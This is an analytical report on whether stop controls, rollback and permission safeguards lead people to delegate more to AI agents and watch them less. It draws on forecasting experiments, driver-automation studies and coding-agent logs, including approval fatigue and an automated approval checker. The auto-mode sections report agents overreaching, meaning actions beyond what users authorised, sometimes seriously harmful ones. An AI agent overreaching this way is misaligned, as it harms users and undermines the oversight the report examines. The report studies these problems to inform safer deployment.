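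*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the student-ranking task to compare full delegation with delegation that a person could correct. The 292 participants chose between forecasts from a model and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. When participants could not adjust the forecast, they chose the model 66% of the time. Being able to adjust it raised this share by 7 percentage points. But their adjustments made the forecasts less accurate, and they were least likely to intervene when the recommendation was furthest from the truth. Participants who could adjust the forecast also reported more confidence in their answers than those who could not.

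The two experiments seem to conflict because their participants had different alternatives. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between the model and their own unaided judgement. Letting them adjust the model's forecasts improved accuracy because it led more of them to use the model, which forecast better than they did. Sele and Chugunova's participants were going to use someone else's forecast anyway, so being able to adjust it mostly gave them a chance to make it less accurate.

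Whether it is good that a stop control changes how much people delegate therefore depends on how well the agent does the work compared with whoever would otherwise do it. If a firm has people copying figures between spreadsheets because managers distrust agents, and an agent would make fewer errors, a rewind function that leads the managers to delegate is valuable even if nobody ever uses it. If the same function leads them to let an agent negotiate with suppliers, and the agent negotiates worse than their staff, they have over-delegated. The experiments show how the permission changes people's choices, but the benefit came from the quality of the particular model used.

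### How little control is enough

The most worrying result for stop controls is that people cared so little about how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. Suppose that forecasts were like delegated work, and each one left to the model caused harm in proportion to its error, while those people made themselves caused none. This was plainly untrue in the experiment, where people's own forecasts were worse than the model's, but it is closer to the situation of a firm that would leave a risky job undone if it couldn't delegate it.

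Adjustments of up to 2 percentiles can remove at most 2 of the model's 17.5 percentiles of average error, or 11%, even if they are always in the right direction. This puts an upper limit on s, and the break-even formula then gives the growth in use that would cancel the benefit.

| Permitted adjustment | Most error it could remove | Growth in use that would cancel this | Actual growth in use |
|---|---|---|---|
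| Up to 10 percentiles | 57% | 133% | 51% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 29% | 40% | 51% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 11% | 13% | 45% |

At 10 percentiles, the control could still have reduced total harm. At 5, the extra use would have slightly more than cancelled the benefit, and at 2 it would have offset about 350% of it. With danger as the only restraint and an elasticity of 1, the earlier cost model predicts that use would grow by only 13% at the lowest setting. People in that model respond to the loss they avoid, while these participants apparently responded to having any control at all.

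Similarly, a stop button that rarely works in time may make a manager comfortable enough to approve an agent while preventing little of the harm. The problem could be worse in practice than in the experiment, because the experimenters told people exactly how far they could adjust, whereas a manager with a "stop all agents" button usually has no figure for how much control it gives.

This insensitivity is also reassuring, because if delegation rises mainly when operators go from no control to some control, strengthening a control they already have should add little more. People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles could remove five times as much error as those limited to 2, yet the share using the model was only 3 percentage points higher. Most users of coding agents already have an interrupt key, so giving them better rollback may improve safety with only a small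 offset from extra delegation. A first kill switch, by contrast, could lead a cautious organisation to give agents work it had kept from them entirely. This is an inference from forecasts of students' test scores, and Dietvorst and colleagues warn that limits below 2 or above 10 percentiles might have different effects.

Having control may also make people more willing to give it up. In Study 3, those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round were more likely to choose it with no adjustment in the second (30% against 12%). They also trusted it more relative to themselves. Someone who starts by approving an agent's every step and later switches to auto-approve could be doing the same thing. But a simpler explanation for the result is that people who had to accept the model's forecasts in the first round made none of their own, so they never found out how inaccurate theirs were.

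### Attention over a month of assisted driving

A forecaster who may adjust an algorithm's prediction sees it before deciding and can take as long as they like. A driver using partial automation has to notice a problem, usually within seconds. Partial automation keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch the road throughout and can take over at any moment.

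For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvo saloons to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each and filmed them on motorways. All three groups of drivers were more likely to eat, groom themselves or handle a phone with the automation on than without it. In two groups, these distractions became more common in the second half of the month. In the third, they were common from the start, and drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system.

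The third group had the most insistent warnings, so its record gives some reason to doubt that better warnings will solve the problem. Volvo had updated its software by then, and the hands-off warning turned red and sounded increasingly urgent. But the researchers had also recruited people who drove more on motorways, and had changed the training. The first two groups heard mostly about the system's proper uses and limits, while the third heard about its benefits. Any of these differences could explain the result, and with nine or ten drivers in each group, the study can't separate their effects.

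An earlier trial found a stronger change over time. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from IIHS, the US insurers' road-safety research institute, reports that drivers were over twice as likely to seem inattentive after a month with the Volvo system as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Only ten drivers in the trial used this system, and the figure for hands is large partly because people seldom let go of the wheel when driving manually.

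Drivers also learn exactly what a safeguard requires of them. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people new to partial automation who drove a Tesla for a month. If the car could not detect their hands on the steering wheel, it reminded them to apply some force to it. If they did not respond, it sounded alarms and eventually slowed to a stop and locked them out of the feature for the rest of the trip. They drove about 12,000 miles with the automation on and set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles.

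Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated to a louder warning fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time, but they looked away from the road and did other things more often in the seconds around each reminder, and took their hands off the wheel again sooner after it ended. About half of the warnings went to people who already had a hand on the wheel, so some of the nudging was a sensible response to a poor sensor. Still, a company that tracks how quickly its staff answer an agent's approval prompts could be measuring much the same skill.

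### Why people stop watching

Automation complacency can affect even diligent people who know the machine makes mistakes, because watching a system that nearly always works brings almost no reward and other tasks compete for their attention. If one in 200 of an agent's actions is a mistake and checking each action takes 30 seconds, a reviewer finds one mistake for every 100 minutes of checking. If the agent improves until one action in 2,000 is a mistake, finding one takes nearly 17 hours. The remaining mistakes may be just as serious, but the reviewer has far less reason, from day to day, to keep looking.

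Laboratory research supports the idea that people monitor automation less well when they have other work to do. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people perform several tasks in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. People noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between reliable and unreliable periods. When monitoring was the only task, people did it well. An operator who starts an agent in order to do other work has chosen the condition in which people monitor less well.

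Reagan and colleagues also note that simulator studies suggest automating steering weakens drivers' attention more than automating speed alone. A driver using only speed control still has to look at the road to steer, but once the car also steers, none of the driver's own tasks require it. By analogy, an engineer who writes half of a program has to read what the agent wrote, but one who delegates the whole program may never open the files.

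Even an attentive person may fail to correct a mistake. Sele and Chugunova's participants looked at every forecast but still left the worst ones uncorrected, probably because they couldn't tell which ones were wrong. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), incorrect support from a supposed AI system swayed people's judgements of defendants in simulated criminal cases. The power to stop an agent is of little use to someone who relies on the agent's own reports to judge how well it is doing.

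These studies show that people pay less attention when automation does the work, but none shows that being able to take over makes them watch less. Every partially automated car in the trials let the driver take over, so there was no comparison group without that ability. The inattention still reduces how much harm a stop control can prevent, whether or not the control contributed to it.

### What the crash records show

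The records show neither a clear increase in crashes nor a clear safety benefit from partial automation, even though drivers may pay less attention when they use it. IIHS (2024) found that insurance claims fell when cars had automatic emergency braking, but did not fall any further when they also had partial automation. In Nissan Rogues, claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower with forward collision warning and emergency braking, and adding the steering system made no difference. The institute's president called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

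Claims data do not show what kind of road a crash happened on. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, therefore used police reports from 17 states and looked separately at motorways, where drivers mostly use these systems. Nissan Rogues with the system ran into the vehicle ahead 62% less often than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, compared with 49% less often for those with only the warning and emergency braking. The system may not explain the extra reduction, which was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would rarely have it switched on. The extra reduction was also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with the system were more likely to have good headlights. In BMWs, the automation did not significantly reduce the lane-departure crashes it might have prevented.

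This might be a complete offset, with inattention causing as many crashes as smoother following and steady steering prevent. Or the automation may have had few crashes left to prevent once the car could brake by itself. Cicchino's data can't distinguish these explanations, because they record which systems a car had but not whether they were on. The cars were also five to eleven years old when the study appeared, and newer systems may do better. Axios reports that in the insurers' figures from March 2026, cars with emergency braking alone had 13% fewer property-damage claims.

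Individual crashes show more clearly how the power to take over can fail. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two collisions in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at night at more than 70 miles an hour. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered just before impact. In San Antonio, another motorist just ahead had changed lanes in time to miss the same car, so an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash.

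The San Antonio driver had been looking at the car's central screen. The Ford had a camera to detect this, but even a brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer. The Philadelphia driver was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using a phone. The camera could register phone use as attention to the road if the phone was in the line of sight. In announcing the findings, NTSB (2026) also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off emergency braking while in hands-free mode and set the cruise control up to 20 miles an hour above the speed limit. Both settings let drivers reduce a safety margin that the car could have preserved.

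The three people who died were all in cars that the Fords struck or pushed into others. Both Ford drivers had minor injuries. Two crashes don't show how often this happens, and the impaired driver might have crashed in any car. But only the Ford drivers could take over, and the other people on the road depended on them to do so.

Cars with nobody to take over have a much better record. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's driverless vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four US cities. Waymo's automation has to be far more capable than a Ford's, because the company can't count on a passenger to take over. The finding therefore doesn't mean that removing the driver's controls would make a Ford safer. It does suggest that how well the car drives unaided matters more than a nominal right to intervene, at least when the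 person with that right has stopped watching the road.

### From forecasts and cars to AI agents

A wrong forecast for one student did not affect the next student's, but an agent's actions build on each other, so a mistake in the third of 20 steps may spoil the remaining 17. People also adjust a forecast before it counts, which is more like editing an agent's draft than stopping an agent halfway through a job. Rollback is closer to appealing a decision an algorithm has already made, which *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Xia, Tomaino and colleagues, 2023) treats as a separate form of human involvement. People may well feel differently about correcting something beforehand than about repairing it afterwards.

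Participants also had little to lose, at most a $5 bonus in the laboratory study and 50 cents in the online version of Study 2. Someone whose forecasts were off by an average of 60 percentiles lost no more than someone whose forecasts were off by 26. With a customer database at risk, people might want much more than a token power to intervene before they hand anything over, or greater fear might make even a weak control more welcome. Both seem plausible, and these experiments don't show which is right. The cap on losses does resemble what operators face, since their own losses often stop growing long before the harm to other people does.

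Findings about attention carry over more easily from cars to agents in some respects. Drivers look away even though they could die, so it would be surprising if operators, who risk much less, watched more closely. But a driver has a few seconds to react, while many agent mistakes can still be fixed hours later, and someone can find them in a log without having watched the agent. Looking away matters most for actions such as payments and emails, where an operator may have as little time to react as a driver.

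The closest evidence on AI itself concerns what people say they would do. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, showed 56 engineering students seven short videos each, with an AI system's answer to a question about each video. After every answer, the students said whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it but check its output, or delegate fully. They chose checking 59% of the time and full delegation 12%. Even when they gave the system the highest trust rating, they chose checking in 37 cases and full delegation in 27.

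The students also chose to delegate more as the session went on. Even after allowing for their trust in the system, the odds of choosing a more permissive option rose by about 22% with each task. Over seven tasks this would roughly triple the odds, though the margin of error also allows for hardly any change. Some students saw the videos in a fixed order, so the later tasks may have been easier to delegate. The study is a useful warning against relying on surveys of trust, but the students only said whether they would check an imaginary summary and never had to spend time checking one. Records of how often people interrupt coding agents are better evidence of how people actually behave.

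Delegating more and monitoring less could each look harmless in a deployment but do damage together. Suppose a stop control would prevent half the harm if nobody changed their behaviour. If delegation grows by 50%, about as much as use of the adjustable model did in Study 2, harm falls from 100 to 75. If delegation stays the same but people pay less attention and stop half as many incidents in time, s drops to 0.25 and harm again falls to 75. If both happen, harm rises to about 113, leaving the firm worse off than without the control.

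## What records of AI agent use show so far

As developers gain experience, they let coding agents do more without asking permission, and the companies that sell these agents have the logs to measure this. It is harder to tell whether stop controls or rollback contributed to the change, because almost all the developers in the logs already had both.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions and longer runs

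The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's request and stopping.

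The added exposure from extra auto-approval depends on how much harm the approvals had been preventing. If approvals prevent 30% of the harm and the sessions are otherwise alike, raising the share of sessions without approvals from 20% to 40% increases exposure by only about 8%. Exposure would grow much more if users also gave those sessions longer or more sensitive work, which the auto-approve rate doesn't measure.

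Anthropic found that the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January. It suggests that many new users and the end of holiday hobby projects may explain the decline. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so only a very small part of the work got longer.

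Anthropic introduced checkpoints, which let users rewind the agent's edits, at the end of September 2025, just as the longest turns began to grow. That timing is consistent with risk compensation, but Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 4.5, at the same time, and the published figures include no earlier period for comparison. The figures on experience also lack a comparison, because they cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and practically all of them had checkpoints for nearly all of their time with the product.

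Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly every permission prompt, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. About half of users had written a rule letting certain shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. These figures measure different things from the February ones, so the two sets can't be combined into one series, but they suggest a similar trend.

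### Why experienced users might approve less

Risk compensation is one possible explanation. It fits the rise in interruptions, since people would use the stop control more as they relied less on approvals. The forecasting experiments also make it plausible, because people were more willing to use a model when they could adjust it even slightly.

Anthropic interprets the same figures as a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve each action, so they have little to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is compatible with compensation, since users may supervise differently because they can interrupt. The effect on safety depends on whether the interruptions prevent as much harm as the approvals did.

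Users seem to interrupt agents mostly to steer them, so a higher interruption rate doesn't show that users prevent more harm. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 65% had stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

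Users may also be right to trust the agent more. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If an agent makes half as many serious mistakes, checking it half as often can be reasonable. This evidence is limited because Claude judged whether each task had succeeded and the staff worked for the company that built it. Anthropic also notes that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models don't fully explain the growth.

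Selection could produce much of the rise in auto-approval even if no user changed their behavior. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared, five months later, had averaged about five sessions a day, which is unusually heavy use. Suppose that 20% of new users always auto-approve and the rest never do. If 80% of the auto-approvers become heavy users and only 30% of the others do, auto-approvers will make up 40% of heavy users, double their share of new users.

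The default settings also skew the figures. Claude Code at the time asked users to approve every action by default, so any change they made to this could only reduce approvals. Comparing similar users with and without a particular control could separate these explanations, but the published records contain no such comparison.

### How few actions are irreversible

In the same study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (individual actions by agents) from customers who build on its models and had Claude assess them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a human in some way, though Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

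These numbers are more reassuring about single actions than about whole jobs. If irreversible actions occurred at random, an agent that made 100 tool calls would have about a 55% chance of taking at least one. Such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, so most jobs would have none and some would have many. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and its repeated file edits make irreversible actions look rarer than they would if jobs were counted instead of calls. Anthropic also couldn't distinguish real actions from tests.

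The figure is a single snapshot, so it can't show whether rollback has led anyone to delegate more irreversible work. It also doesn't show that operators could undo the other 99.2%, because someone has to notice a mistake before undoing it. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated different kinds of agent failure, and the kinds they considered more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. If their impressions are right, operators stop or reverse a smaller share of serious failures than of trivial ones.

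### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people stop paying close attention to permission prompts after seeing many of them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), users approved 93% of prompts. The August figure was 97%.

A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. If 3% of requests were bad and users refused exactly those, they would be reviewing perfectly while approving 97%. But users do not seem to review that well. In Anthropic's trial with planted dangerous commands, the 1,053 paid testers refused only 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Real users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, so they can be critical when a request gives them something substantial to judge.

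If fatigue is the cause, people should approve less carefully over time whether or not they can undo the result. The testers refused less often as a session went on, and a stop control can't explain that decline because their controls stayed the same.

Fatigue from permission prompts can also lead people to delegate more. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards switching off permission checks entirely. The logs don't show whether an engineer turned off prompts out of irritation or because rewinding feels safe.

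Developers report similar behavior in themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 21% said they approved them by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, read nothing and tested the result afterwards.

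In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who reviewed code carefully. A developer can read every line an agent writes and still approve a command that deletes a folder, because the deletion may never appear in the code. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Usage could otherwise have explained it, since heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more actions.

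Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that prolonged use of agents also erodes the skills and attention that supervision requires. Their position paper draws heavily on research into other kinds of automation. If they are right, s will fall over time for any control that needs a watchful human.

### What developers say would make them delegate more

Developers' own accounts are the clearest evidence that safeguards increase delegation. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more likely to grant an agent permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55% said the same about safeguards that constrained risky actions. Three interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox, a workspace that limits what it can reach. One survey respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to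 avoid having to pay attention all the time.

This is consistent with risk compensation, but it isn't necessarily over-delegation. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, so giving the agent more freedom inside one may be sensible. The interviews contain little sign that rollback has the same effect. One interviewee who relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes still questioned requests to delete files, and preferred to do any justified deletion by hand.

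Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. In 34 of 175 usable answers (19%), developers asked for mistakes to be reversible or limited in their damage. One wanted a guarantee that "every change could be cleanly reverted when something goes wrong". The question was open-ended, so these developers raised the subject unprompted, and they were describing what would change their own behaviour. Better rollback is therefore likely to lead at least some of them to delegate more.

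Developers' answers about autonomy are still only predictions about their own behavior, and far more answers (66%) asked for agents that do the work reliably than mentioned reversibility. Wu and colleagues also asked what one thing developers would fix or add. Among the 90 who answered both questions, 13% mentioned reversibility in connection with autonomy and 9% named it as the one thing they would change, a difference small enough to be chance. Some developers may want rollback simply because it is useful, not because it would lead them to delegate more.

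The same survey found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy used more safeguards. Wu and colleagues tested 110 links between autonomy in different development activities and the use of different safeguards, and none was statistically significant. Such a comparison could easily miss a real effect, so this result does not necessarily contradict the answers about reversibility.

For example, suppose that 100 developers are cautious and 100 are bold, and that 80 of the cautious ones and 40 of the bold ones use a safeguard. Without it, 20% of cautious developers and 50% of bold ones would give their agents high autonomy. Suppose the safeguard raises each user's chance of doing so by 12.5 percentage points. The share giving high autonomy would then be 42.5% among both the 120 developers with the safeguard and the 80 without it. A survey would show no link between the safeguard and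 high autonomy, even though the safeguard increased it, because cautious developers were more likely to adopt the safeguard.

The survey could also have missed a modest link. With about 200 people and a correction for 110 tests, a correlation would need to be roughly 0.25 to be statistically significant, which is fairly strong for survey answers. Some of the safeguards are also limits on delegation. Most respondents (63%) required approval or warnings before risky actions, which by definition means delegating less and would mask a tendency to delegate more in other ways. Wu and colleagues caution that a nonsignificant result doesn't show that no relationship exists.

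In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. At least in this sample, people who delegate more do not seem to compensate by checking the remaining prompts more carefully.

The evidence is mixed on whether people delegate more only when mistakes would do little harm. Pochampally and An (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 students use an agent for five everyday tasks. The students gave it wide freedom on low-stakes work but insisted on confirming irreversible actions that other people would see. If operators behaved this way, rollback would mostly lead them to delegate work where it can undo mistakes. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, the type of activity explained only 2% of the variation in autonomy, compared with 28% for differences between developers. The students were judging particular actions, whereas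 a developer often chooses one permission setting for a whole session, including any emails and payments.

### Experiments on supervising agents

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a randomised study that comes closer to testing how people respond to a safeguard. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Some approved actions one at a time, while others first set four standing rules, which could still refer an action to them for a decision. In the initial sample of 94 people, those who had written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user had authorised. Only 16 people were in the group with rules, and the margin of error puts the difference anywhere from about 10 to 40 points.

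Participants with rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them as prompts, compared with 40% for those who approved actions one by one. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel protected, so they took less care with the prompts they still received. But the rules determined which actions led to prompts, and those may have been the ones that looked most acceptable. The paper therefore warns against treating the gap as an effect of the rules. The study also replaced one safeguard with another, whereas a stop control is usually added to an operator's existing safeguards.

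People who are free to overrule an agent may seldom do so when its work looks plausible. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake.

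### Auto mode as a worked example

Anthropic introduced auto mode, a safeguard in which a second AI model takes over the approvals, partly so that people could delegate more. It is not a stop control that the operator can use, but there are figures on both how well it protects and how much people use it.

Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached, and auto mode missed 17% of them. Anthropic calls this a substantial improvement for people who had run the agent with no checks, and "arguably a regression" for those who had carefully approved every action. Whether a general switch to auto mode helps therefore depends on how many people were in each group.

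Suppose that careful reviewers miss 5% of overreaching actions, an invented figure, and that people with no checks miss all of them. If p is the share of users with no checks, and everyone's agents overreach equally often, the share missed before the switch is

0.05 × (1 − p) + p.

If everyone moves to auto mode, the share missed is 17%. The switch increases the number of missed actions if fewer than about 13% of users had no check at all before.

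The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. That puts the break-even share of unchecked users between about 5% and 26%. Anthropic also drew the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The test therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which auto mode may be better or worse at catching.

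The August figures suggest that enough sessions ran unchecked for a switch to auto mode to reduce overreach overall, since 25% of sessions started with nearly all prompts off. If those sessions also accounted for 25% of overreaching actions, 29% of all overreaching actions went through before the switch, and moving everyone to auto mode would cut this to 17%.

But changing the default doesn't change every user's setting. Anthropic kept the existing setting for users who had pinned a different mode, and offered some others a one-time prompt to switch. People who deliberately turned off all checks are among the most likely to keep their setting. If only the manual reviewers switch, the effect of the new default depends heavily on how well they had been reviewing.

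| Share of overreach that manual reviewers miss | Missed before the switch | Missed if everyone switches | Missed if only manual reviewers switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 17% | 38% |
| 50% | 63% | 17% | 38% |
| 86% | 90% | 17% | 38% |

The bottom row uses the record of the human testers in Anthropic's trial, who let through 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode let through 116 of them. At those rates, exposure would have to grow almost eightfold to cancel the benefit of moving from manual review to auto mode. Developers working on their own projects probably do better than the testers, but they would have to catch more than 83% of overreach to beat auto mode's record on the 52 real cases, and few people who approve 97% of prompts are likely to do that.

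Delegation seems to grow with auto mode. Among business customers who adopted it, users submit about 25% more code changes, and Anthropic says tasks run longer without interruption. Adopters may have been more productive anyway, so auto mode may not have caused all of the increase. If exposure also rose by 25%, the offset would be only about 4%, based on the trial's figures.

A count of code changes may understate the growth in exposure, however. Nuro, another customer, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight and has finished work ready for review by morning. An interrupt key does little if nobody is watching. The automatic check makes it practical to give up much of the interrupt key's protection, and it then has to make up for both the missing approvals and the missing interruptions.

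Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't show how often sessions were flagged in each mode. If the same people produced 2.6 times as many flagged sessions after switching to auto mode, because they ran more or longer tasks, the total number of harmful sessions would be about the same. Anthropic also sells the product, and the users had chosen their own modes.

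### When output doubles and the failure rate stays flat

A company that produces more work can have more failures in total even if each piece of work is as safe as before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief ordered a doubling of engineering output with AI in June 2025. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

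The company could revert faulty changes, a form of rollback, but developers had been able to do this long before output grew, and nothing suggests that it caused the growth. The order gave them a separate reason to produce more, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Output changed little around the date of the order. It rose when individual developers started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

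The share of changes that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. If 2% of changes failed in both periods, a developer who made 21.2 changes a month would cause about 0.4 failures, and one who made 44.3 would cause about 0.9. Company-wide, the number of changes grew 3.1-fold, so a constant failure rate would mean about three times as many failures.

The measured increase was smaller. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all changes per developer rose 1.8-fold, so the share of changes that were reverts fell by about 22%. The additional reverts could be well worth accepting if the extra work is valuable and the failures are easy to undo. But a manager who looks only at the share of changes that are reverts will conclude that risk has fallen, when the number of failures that reach customers may have risen.

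Reverts also measure only the failures that someone noticed and decided to undo, and the share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. Fewer reverts per change could therefore mean better code or less scrutiny. He et al. found no clear rise in follow-up bug fixes within two weeks of an AI-written change, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither reverts nor follow-up fixes capture slow-growing problems or outages.

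Other records also show a decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on changes without such signs. Some of the changes without signs of AI use probably involved it too, but the similar decline makes it hard to attribute the drop in comments to trust in agents alone. When people do review AI-generated code, they may work harder at it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research on 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people.

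The comprehension study also contains a good example of selection. The contributors it calls fleet operators, who show the most signs of automation, now have a human reviewer on fewer than 30% of their changes, compared with about 80% for changes without signs of AI. But in early 2024, before they had any agents to stop or rewind, the same group's review rate was already only about 50%, so more than half of today's gap existed then.

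## Which conditions make offsetting more or less likely

Researchers can't use existing records of agent use to separate the effect of a stop control from the effects of practice, better models and selection. Anyone judging a particular deployment therefore has to ask whether its circumstances favour offsetting, and can start with four conditions from road-safety research. Hedlund, in a lecture published in 2000, argued that these conditions govern whether people compensate for a safety measure. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, summarises them: people must notice the measure, be affected by it, have a motive to change their behaviour, and be free to do so.

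Under Hedlund's rules of thumb, people are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure that fails any one of four conditions. A deployment that meets only three should therefore show little offsetting. The rules don't predict how much offsetting will occur when all four are met.

### Applying Hedlund's conditions to agents

A developer who rewinds an agent twice a day knows about the rewind function, but may never have heard of a kill switch that only the security team can use. A switch the developer doesn't know about can't make them bolder, although it may embolden the manager who bought it. It helps to ask the people who assign work to agents what they could undo, and how. If they can't say, the control probably isn't influencing them much.

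One experiment challenges this condition. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave participants an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Helmet wearers scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, although they thought of the helmet only as part of the eye tracker and it could not protect them from anything in the task. If the same happened with agents, being able to roll back file changes might also make an operator bolder about letting an agent send emails. But this is a single laboratory result, and most studies of cyclists have found no increase in risk-taking from wearing a helmet.

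The second condition, that the measure affects people, covers how it changes the task and how safe they feel. Vrolix also lists six factors that the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik proposed, including that drivers adapt more to measures that prevent accidents than to measures that make injuries less severe. The usual explanation is that drivers get feedback from better brakes at every junction but none from an airbag until a crash. Stop controls limit the damage after an agent has made a mistake, so Elvik's factor alone implies that they should cause little offsetting. But a rewind function gives feedback with every use, which supports the earlier comparison with anti-lock brakes. An emergency kill switch that nobody has ever pressed is more like the airbag. How often people use a control in ordinary work is therefore a useful sign of whether they will adapt to it.

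Operators' most immediate motive for reviewing less is the time it saves, and that motive grows when managers or competitors press for more output. *The Perils of Agency* reports interviews with 35 agent developers at IBM. Ten described reducing risk as competing with business priorities, and nine had put off safety work for lack of time. *Grounded Theory and Social Psychology Approach*, a study of construction workers, similarly describes how a tight schedule can push people who know the dangers into unsafe work. It adds that some workers take more risks because they trust their safety equipment, but it bases this on risk homeostasis theory, so it isn't independent support for risk compensation.

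Pressure to produce more can also raise delegation when the controls stay the same. This may have happened at the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output. If delegation rises after a new production target and not after a new control, the target is the more likely cause. The control may still contribute, because people can point to it when someone objects.

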